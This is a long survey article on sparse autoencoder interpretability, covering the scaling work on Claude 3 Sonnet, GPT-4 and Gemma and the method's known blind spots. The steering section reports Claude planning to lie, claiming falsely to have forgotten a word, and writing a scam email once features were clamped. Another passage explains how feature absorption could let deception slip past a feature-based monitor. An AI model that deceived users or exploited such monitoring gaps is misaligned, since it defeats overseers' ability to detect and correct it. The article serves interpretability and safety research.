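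The main evidence about the typical feature was human judgement. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, scored features and neurons without being told which was which. He gave each a score out of 14 for his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens that the feature made more likely. He scored samples from the whole range of each feature's activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the examples that activate them most. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it comes from 412 samples drawn from 162 features and neurons, all scored by one person who had worked on the project and might sometimes have guessed which kind he was seeing.

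The researchers also had Claude explain each feature and scored the explanations with the method Bills and colleagues had applied to GPT-2. Features again scored higher than neurons. In a related test, Claude used the explanation to predict whether a feature or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

A feature can get a high automated score even if it reflects only the text and nothing the model has learned from it. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Its features had a *higher* median score for predicted activity than those of the real model. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which is easy to describe and predict. The real model did better only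 on the other tests. Jermyn rated the real features higher, and Claude's guesses about output tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled model.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights, then searched it for the closest match to each of the first model's features. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that different vision models learn the same features (universality), so measuring the similarity was an advance. However, two models with the same design and training text are the easiest case.

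The features found depended on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, one responded to base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third puzzled the researchers until they realised that it fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. Larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The researchers had not specified any of these features in advance, which is an argument for Olah's preference for working upwards from the features. But the splitting complicates the completeness claim, because if features keep dividing as the autoencoder grows, a complete list may not have a definite length. Bricken and colleagues allowed that asking for the correct number of features might not be a well-posed question.

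"Towards Monosemanticity" said the question it was "least able to answer" was how much of the layer its features accounted for. The 4,096 features recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides, and an autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. In informal experiments, however, the researchers reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small perceptron layer, so features that score highly could still miss a good deal of what the layer does. A stricter test would replace the activations with those that an AI predicts from the written explanations alone. The paper estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

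Neel Nanda replicated the core result on another one-layer model and published a comment alongside the original. A significant fraction of his features were interpretable, but more than half fired extremely rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights. He could not work out what these rare features meant. Adly Templeton and two colleagues at Anthropic later reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that such features took up most of the capacity of very wide autoencoders, which made the autoencoders harder to scale.

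### Two small models with several layers

In September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's results came out, a second team published much the same idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of that team wrote that both groups were following an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, and that the two projects were a form of replication. The second team worked mostly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. These models were still tiny, with 70 and 410 million weights, but they had several layers. Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

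Cunningham and colleagues scored features by the automated method and compared them with individual neurons, random directions and two standard ways of splitting data into components. In early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than any of these. This advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. They suggested that autoencoders may work less well there, or that the scoring method may be flawed, because late features are often easier to understand from their effect on the output than from the text that activates them. The scores were modest in absolute terms. They printed the first five features of one layer without selecting them, and the correlations between predicted and actual activity were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is perfect.

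Their more informative experiment used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with another name in Bob's place, saved the feature strengths, and copied some of them into the original run to see how few would change its answer to the other name. This took fewer features than components from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The result gives the circuit claim a little support, since a few features accounted for most of one behaviour, but it covers only one task, which researchers had already studied closely.

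Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledged their method's shortcomings. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.47, close to the rise in the invented example. In the autoencoders trained on perceptron layers, many features never fired. The team called a complete list of features that could guarantee safety "an ambitious dream", and hoped their work was a step towards it.

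### From one layer to a frontier model

Popular accounts were less restrained. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* said Anthropic claimed to have looked inside an AI and "seen its soul", though it also explained why nobody could yet do this for GPT-4.

The one-layer results did show that the decomposition claim can be true of a real network. The features had meanings a person could name, affected the output in the expected way, and could not be found by looking only at neurons. Before 2023, superposition was largely a hypothesis from toy networks. Researchers had now used a method based on that hypothesis to find what it predicted in a model trained on ordinary text.

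Much of this success may have depended on the model having only one layer. A feature in a one-layer model acts almost directly on the probabilities of the next token, so the feature for base64 can be read either as recognising base64 or as predicting more of it. Bricken and colleagues noted that this nearly linear structure made features more likely to be directions, and made the result less likely to carry over to deeper models. They were reassured by Cunningham and colleagues' work on deeper models. But some features in a frontier model's middle layers affect only later features, and the fading scores in Pythia suggested that depth might matter. A one-layer model also could not contain anything much like a plan or an intention to deceive, so studying one could not show whether such things take the form of features.

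It was also unclear whether the method would scale to larger models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 times as many features as neurons, for a single perceptron layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion weights. Because many features are rare, training it might also require a large part of the original training text, and they thought it could cost more than the model it was meant to explain. They did not know how the required number of features grows with the size of the model. Even in their one-layer transformer, larger autoencoders kept finding rarer features, which suggested to them that there were more to find.

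Anthropic's remark that the next obstacle was engineering roughly fits the cost of training, but the paper also lists open problems that more computing power would not solve. The researchers had no systematic way to tell whether the features they extracted were good ones, and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. They also expected that even with a perfect set of features, they would face another fundamental barrier in getting from thousands or millions of small explanations to an account of what the whole model does.

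## Did sparse autoencoders scale to frontier models?

Until 2024, the claim that sparse autoencoders would scale rested on language models too small for practical use. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model, or whether anyone could afford it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tried it on larger models in 2024, and the results largely removed both doubts. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on a frontier model, and many of the features it finds make sense to people. But they have found only a small part of the features that such a model probably has.

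### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. It was the company's medium-sized model, just below the frontier. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it has fewer dimensions than the perceptron layers, so training takes less compute, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there.

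The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues first trained many small autoencoders and found that the training loss fell along a regular curve as they used more computing power. They used that curve to decide how to divide a larger amount of computing power between more features and more training steps. Anthropic compared the increase in size to going from "a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn-V". Some of the difficulty was engineering. According to Strad, a blogger who summarised a discussion among the team, the earlier autoencoders had run on a single graphics processor, while the new ones needed several, and shuffling petabytes of training data became a bottleneck.

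The largest dictionary had almost 34 million features, but about two-thirds were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last row of the table is for the autoencoder OpenAI trained on GPT-4.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
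| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Expanding the Claude dictionary eightfold, from 4 million features to 34 million, gave only about four times as many live features. Some of the inactive features may simply have represented things that appear less than once in 10 million tokens. In all three Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

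### What the features responded to

The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on mentions of other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The feature was, on average, the most active one on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the researchers tried, including Korean, Greek and Vietnamese. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

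Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code. It fired when "right" was misspelled "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and other invalid operations. When the researchers turned the feature up on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they turned it far down on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

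They chose these examples because the features were easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons with the automated method Bricken and colleagues had used, this time with the larger model Claude 3 Opus. The features scored significantly higher on average. Most features also did not duplicate single neurons, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

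Tests like these are better at showing that a concept is present when its feature fires than that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring the second. Gao and colleagues warned that automated scoring can overlook text that fits an explanation but doesn't make the feature fire. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. They expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow, because features become more specific and a vague explanation covers more text on which they don't fire.

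### Golden Gate Claude

To test whether a feature influences the model's behavior, the researchers clamped it, fixing its strength at a chosen value while the rest of the model ran as usual. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic built a version of the model on this principle, called Golden Gate Claude, and Amodei recalls that it became obsessed with the bridge.

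This is good evidence that the researchers interpreted the feature correctly. They inferred its meaning from the texts that activated it, and that meaning also predicted what happened in conversations where the feature would normally have been inactive. The result is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because an activation of ten times the natural maximum never occurs without intervention.

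Some other features were more directly related to safety. Claude normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one when the researchers clamped a feature for scam emails. When they set a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. They also asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do on request, and Claude said it had. Turning up either a feature for inner conflict or one for openness and honesty made it admit that it had not.

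Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. They had found a feature for treacherous turns, in which someone behaves well until betrayal becomes advantageous, but Claude's training data presumably included many stories with that plot. They thought it more important to find out when such features become active.

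### GPT-4 and Gemma

Two weeks later, OpenAI published an autoencoder for GPT-4 with changes meant to reduce the number of dead features. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty on feature strengths and kept only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. They also started each feature's encoder weights at the same values as its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trained dead features to predict the part of the activation that the live ones had missed. Up to 90% of features died without such measures, but only 7% did in a dictionary of 16 million features trained with them on 40 billion tokens.

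GPT-4 was clearly a frontier model, so this is the better test of the scaling claim. When GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstructions, it performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the dictionary may miss much of what GPT-4 gained from the other nine-tenths. Gao and colleagues also wrote that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough, though they thought that better techniques and greater scale might fix this. OpenAI added in its own summary that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

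Larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and for them the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results includes a floor below which the error cannot fall. With 128 active features per token, the formula leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained for a dictionary of 16 million features and about 18% for one of unlimited size. The 18% figure is an extrapolation far beyond anything they trained, and they were surprised to need a floor. If the floor is real, a bigger dictionary alone would never make the reconstruction complete.

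Earlier in 2024, Google DeepMind had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its interpretability team's two main goals. That summer it released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for the openly available Gemma 2 models. They covered every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and some layers of the version with 27 billion. Together they had over 30 million features, many of which probably overlapped. Training them took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-weight model. The Gemma models were well below the frontier, but outside researchers could now study features without paying to train the autoencoders, which they could not do with the Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries.

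### Boroughs without a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested the coverage of their feature dictionaries on lists of things Claude 3 Sonnet knew. The model could name all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them. The researchers entered each borough's name, had Claude describe the five most active features, and judged whether any description singled out that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found a feature for only about 60% of the boroughs.

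They ran the same check on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each group. Whether a name had a feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. A name had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an even chance would require about a billion live features.

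The reconstruction may still preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state could together identify New York City. The model could still use this combination, but a person searching the list of features for New York City would not find it, and the completeness claim depends on being able to search the list.

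The required training data also grows with the dictionary. If an autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, then ten times as many features need ten times as much text. Training compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise a hundredfold. On this reasoning, going from 12 million live features to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would multiply the compute by about 7,000. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, with the number of tokens rising as the 0.65th power of the number of features. That would multiply the compute by about 1,500, but they expected the trend to break down, because otherwise each feature would eventually get almost no examples to learn from.

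These figures are for a single layer. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms. The work on Sonnet showed how much researchers could find with a practical amount of compute, but it did not solve the problem of scaling to every feature, which Bricken and colleagues had feared for large models a year before.

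Nobody knows how many features there are to find. Amodei's 2025 estimate implies coverage of about 3%, which is probably too high because the 30 million features he counted seem to include the dead ones. The 12 million live features are only 1.2% of the billion he thought a small model might have, and Sonnet was not a small model. OpenAI thought that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Templeton and colleagues gave no estimate and doubted whether a total was the right thing to ask for. A "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, so some of the added features were finer divisions of concepts already found. Others were new, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

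A larger dictionary does not reliably keep the features found in a smaller one. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-relevant features from the 1-million dictionary and looked for related ones in the 34-million dictionary. By its author's count, only 7 recurred. This is one person's matching of a hand-picked set, and other readers might have matched more. But if the features found depend on which dictionary an auditor happens to train, the auditor could miss a dangerous one.

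### A forecast with a score

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before "Scaling Monosemanticity" came out, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper, each with a probability. He scored them the day the paper appeared. Very few other forecasts in this field have had such a definite result.

| | What the paper would do | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
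| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Pick some readable features and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Adapt the model through its features better than standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No |
| 5 | Use the autoencoder to strip out abilities that its training data did not exercise | 20% | No |
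| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that its training data did contain | 25% | No |
| 7 | Find and fix a new fault that its training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detect unusual inputs, such as attempts to get round safeguards, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| 9 | Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| 10 | Edit arbitrary behaviours chosen in advance | 5% | No |

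The paper did the three things that Casper had thought more likely than not, and none of the others he had made predictions about. He still concluded that it had underperformed. For each prediction with probability p, he gave the paper 1 − p points if it did the thing and −p if it did not, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the sum of the probabilities, 3.74.

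That is a narrow margin for calling the paper a disappointment. If the ten events were independent, Casper's probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven. The sign of the score also depends on his judgment of the sixth event. He didn't count it because Anthropic had not shown that its method could compete with others, which he had said alongside the original prediction was necessary for the result to be useful. A more lenient judge might have counted the experiment in which Claude stopped pretending to have forgotten a word, which would have made the score +0.26.

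Few of the predictions are about scaling, either, since most concern whether the features would be useful. On usefulness, Casper's criticism was stronger than his arithmetic. Anthropic had chosen which behaviours to change after seeing which features it had, and it had not compared the results with those of established ways to edit a model. Casper also worried about how such work reached the public. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Readers of his post replied that the firm was to blame, not Anthropic. Olah was more careful when he discussed the new paper with the New York Times, saying that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

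The second test of Casper's list was a Manifold market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. It would resolve as "yes" if anyone publicly achieved eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Three were already done, so a "yes" required five of the remaining seven. The market's creator presumed that this had not happened, gave traders a few days to argue otherwise, and then resolved it as "no".

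### Larger dictionaries since 2024

After 2024, reports on sparse autoencoders no longer led with dictionary size. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covered the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights, spread over many layers and models. Anthropic still develops the method. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June introduced a variant called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, and a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes breaking activations into dictionary features as routine. As of early December 2026, the 34-million-feature dictionary from May 2024 still appears to be the largest that any company has reported for a commercial model.

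## What do sparse autoencoders miss or distort?

Even the largest autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 left a good part of the activations unexplained. If the unexplained part consisted only of undiscovered features, larger autoencoders would eventually explain it. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether it does, and whether the features autoencoders find are the ones the model uses.

### Why a small error can do large damage

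An autoencoder's training treats all errors of the same length alike, but the language model doesn't. At the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a table of numbers to get a score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities. This multiplication stretches some directions much more than others. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) writes the effect as a sum. If the error has size e₁, e₂ and so on along these directions, and the table stretches them by σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the squared error in the scores is

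σ₁²e₁² + σ₂²e₂² + …

while the autoencoder's training reduces only e₁² + e₂² + ….

Suppose the table that turns activations into word scores stretches one direction by 5 and another by 1, and an activation has length 3. An error of 0.2 along either direction leaves 0.04 of the squared length of 9 unexplained, less than half a percent. But the error changes the scores by 1 along the first direction and by 0.2 along the second. If two words each had a 50% probability and the whole change went into the gap between their scores, the error along the first direction would move them to 73% and 27%, and the error along the second would move them to 55% and 45%.

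In 2024, Wes Gurnee measured this kind of damage in GPT-2 small. He replaced the activations at one layer with either an autoencoder's reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals, then compared how much each change shifted the model's next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the reconstructions shifted them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap was much smaller for autoencoders trained on attention outputs. The gap remained when he replaced the activation of only one token, so errors accumulating over a long passage can't fully explain it.

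Gurnee called the errors pathological, but his comparison with random directions may account for much of the gap. Activations hardly vary along most random directions, so changes along them should have little effect on a model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that instead moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. The gap disappeared in that comparison. This suggests that the errors are not unusual, but also that they lie along directions the model uses and so are not harmless noise.

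### Dark matter

Olah wrote in a note that Anthropic published in July 2024 that the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were only a small part of what the model contained. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which implies at least a hundred times as many features, all of them rarer.

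Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that had so far shown only the brightest stars. The vast majority of features might be too rare for anyone ever to detect, and he called these the dark matter of neural networks. Each would matter less than a common feature because it comes up less often. Reaching them would require versions of dictionary learning that are orders of magnitude more efficient, which Olah thought possible but very uncertain. Anthropic asked readers to treat his note like remarks at a lab meeting, not a finished paper.

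On this account, the missing part consists of ordinary features that are too rare to find. Engels and his co-authors used "dark matter" more broadly, for everything an autoencoder fails to explain, and tested whether it behaves like a collection of missing features. They ran hundreds of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations. They then tried to predict each autoencoder's error vectors from the activations with a linear map, which computes every coordinate of the prediction as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If the autoencoder simply lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's contribution, and a weighted sum can recover much of it.

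The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. A similar test explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. The map did more than undo shrinkage, although the Gemma reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the activations. If it had only undone shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly along the activation, but the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, was only about 0.5.

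The other part of the error, which no weighted sum of the activation predicts, is more troubling for anyone hoping to list every feature. At the middle layers of both Gemma models, this nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same, while the linear part shrank. Engels and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total error. It levelled off above the nonlinear part, so on their extrapolation some linear error would remain at any dictionary size. This is consistent with the error floor that Gao and colleagues had needed for GPT-4. At other layers, the nonlinear part fell a little as dictionaries grew.

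Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each of the linear and nonlinear parts of the error to see whether they differ in kind. The one trained on the nonlinear part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest and come from the error of a single autoencoder. But the nonlinear part cannot be noise, because adding it back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size.

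They also tried a slower, more accurate method for choosing feature strengths with the same dictionary. It cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of that part.

### Features that are not single directions

One possible cause is that some of what a model represents doesn't lie along straight lines. Engels, with different co-authors, had earlier found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. In the best-known example, the days of the week are arranged in order around a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday.

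Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that every feature is a direction and that an activation is a weighted sum of a few of these directions. If a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, about 51 degrees apart, an autoencoder with one direction per day can reconstruct each day exactly with one active feature. But if the model also represents midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday as the point halfway between those days, the nearest direction is 25.7 degrees away, and the best reconstruction with that direction alone leaves sin²(25.7°), or 19%, of the squared length unexplained. With 70 directions evenly spaced around the circle, the worst error falls to 0.2%.

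The dictionary can therefore approximate the circle as closely as its size allows, but it does so by splitting one feature into many, and no particular number of pieces is correct. The number of arrows needed for a closer approximation rises steeply for shapes with more dimensions. Halving the distance between neighbouring arrows takes twice as many on a circle, but about 32 times as many on a five-dimensional surface.

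Olah did not think this refuted the idea that features are linear. In the July 2024 updates he separated two claims that *Toy Models of Superposition* had treated as one: that each feature has a single dimension, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought the second was much deeper. Most interpretability work, in his view, could adapt to features with several dimensions with little change, but if addition and scaling failed, it would be "back to the drawing board". Each point on the circle still has a direction, so a researcher can detect Tuesdays using one direction. Making a complete list of features is harder, because a continuous circle contains infinitely many directions and none is special.

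In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up token lengths to know how much of the line is left. The researchers found that it represents the running character count on a curved, low-dimensional surface, and that families of sparse features divide this surface into pieces. They compared these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

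The study supports using autoencoders as a research tool, since their features helped to reveal the curve. But reading the features one at a time can mislead. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the work on openly available models and found features that each respond most strongly around a particular position and more weakly on either side. The automatic labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

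Curvature may also explain why larger dictionaries help less at some layers than at others. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured the shape of the activations at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and compared it with the errors of 844 published autoencoders. In the larger model, curvature alone predicted 87% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, even for layers left out of the fit. Because activations change steadily from layer to layer, the team also tested whether depth was the real cause by leaving out whole blocks of neighbouring layers. Measurements of shape predicted the results for those layers better than any curve based on depth.

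They then made 150 artificial shapes, varying curvature and number of dimensions separately, and trained autoencoders on each. Shapes with more dimensions needed larger dictionaries for the same improvement. Curved shapes kept more error even with the largest dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the 13 perfectly flat shapes almost exactly, as the method's assumption implies. A combination of a few arrows always lies in a flat slice of the space, and a curved surface bends away from it.

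Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers, and their largest dictionaries were finite. They showed that the error falls very slowly at the dictionary sizes people can train, but they don't claim that this limit is permanent.

### Features that split and features that fall silent

The features an autoencoder does find may not mean quite what their names suggest. As dictionaries grow, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, as the "San Francisco" feature did in Claude. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case at the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". They thought such splitting did little harm, because a person can find both features and use them separately or together. It mainly weakens the idea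 that a model has a definite list of features. They also cite a team that trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into components such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Absorption is harder to notice. At a slightly later layer of the same model, one feature appears to detect tokens that begin with "s". It activates on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. A separate feature for "short" represents its first letter instead.

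The sparsity penalty causes a "starts with S" feature to stay off on some words that start with S. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two arrows at right angles, each of length 1, and the word "short" activates both at strength 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each has a penalty of 2. If its "short" feature instead learns the diagonal arrow that combines the two, that feature alone reconstructs the activation exactly at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off, or the letter would be counted twice. Combining the arrows also helps an autoencoder that limits the number of active features, because it needs one active feature for this word instead of two.

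Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features that pointed in unrelated directions. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature fired only alongside another, more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

Researchers tested whether the "short" feature in Gemma carried information about the word's first letter. Its direction matched the probe for "s" only about a fifth as well as the main "s" feature's direction did, but it fired about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing only the part of its direction that didn't match the probe made little difference.

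"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders it tested, with worse absorption in wider and sparser ones. The paper measures only features for first letters, which are unusually easy to check, and it considers its count conservative because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed meaning. Absorption matters most when an auditor relies on a feature not firing as evidence. An auditor watching a feature for deception might see nothing because a narrower feature, for one common kind of deception, had absorbed it. Inspecting only the texts on which the broader feature fires can miss this gap.

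### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If autoencoders uncovered the model's own features, two trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine between the two features' directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

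Two sparse autoencoder dictionaries for a perceptron layer in Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, each with 32,000 features, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less and longer training increased the overlap, so some of the mismatch may reflect unfinished training.

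The unmatched features were, on average, harder to interpret than the shared ones, but many were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an AI given that description could usually tell which texts would activate it. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Each run had therefore missed features that a person would want it to find.

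Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. It was higher for those trained with the older penalty on feature strengths than for those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, the approach Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the older type and smaller dictionaries, found over 90% agreement.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains a proof that shows how the disagreement can arise. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one direction v. The obvious dictionary contains v itself. Now take a direction u at right angles to v, and use two arrows of length 1 at 80 degrees on either side of v, one leaning towards u and one away from it:

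d₁ = 0.17v + 0.98u, d₂ = 0.17v − 0.98u

Adding the two arrows cancels u and leaves about 0.35v, so giving both a strength of 2.88 rebuilds v exactly. Any other direction at right angles to v would work as well as u, so infinitely many dictionaries can rebuild v exactly. Arrows from two such dictionaries can have a cosine of only 0.03, which Paulo and Belrose would have counted as no match. Removing one of the two arrows leaves an error over eight times the squared length of the activation, so a test that switches off one feature at a time would make each arrow look very important.

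If an autoencoder only caps the number of active features, and the cap is two or more, nothing in its training favors v over the pair. A penalty on feature strengths does favor v, because the penalty is 1 for v alone and 5.76 for the pair. This may partly explain why the older type agreed more. Real activations vary along many directions at once, and training need not reach such an odd solution, so the proof shows only that perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

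Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses. This seriously weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders find a complete set of features. It does less to weaken the claim that they decompose activations usefully, since two good decompositions of the same activations can contain different features.

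### Readable features in untrained networks

An autoencoder can also find interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues used such a network as a control for their one-layer transformer in 2023. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and randomized models. An AI described each feature, then judged from the description alone whether highlighted words in a text activated it.

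The scores were similar for trained and random networks, and the gap narrowed as the models got bigger. The scores fell nearly to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token with fresh random noise.

Features found in a random network may score well because a given word still enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. The layers scramble that list in the same way whenever the word appears, so an autoencoder can learn to recognise the result. "Fires on the word Tuesday" is then a correct description of a feature and gets a high score, even though the network does not use the information.

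*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this result as part of a wider pattern. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The then-standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. In the paper's example from AI, a simple probe on a BERT language model with random weights could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Correcting for multiple comparisons is enough to remove the salmon result, but not an effect that is large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore recommends routinely running every method on a random network.

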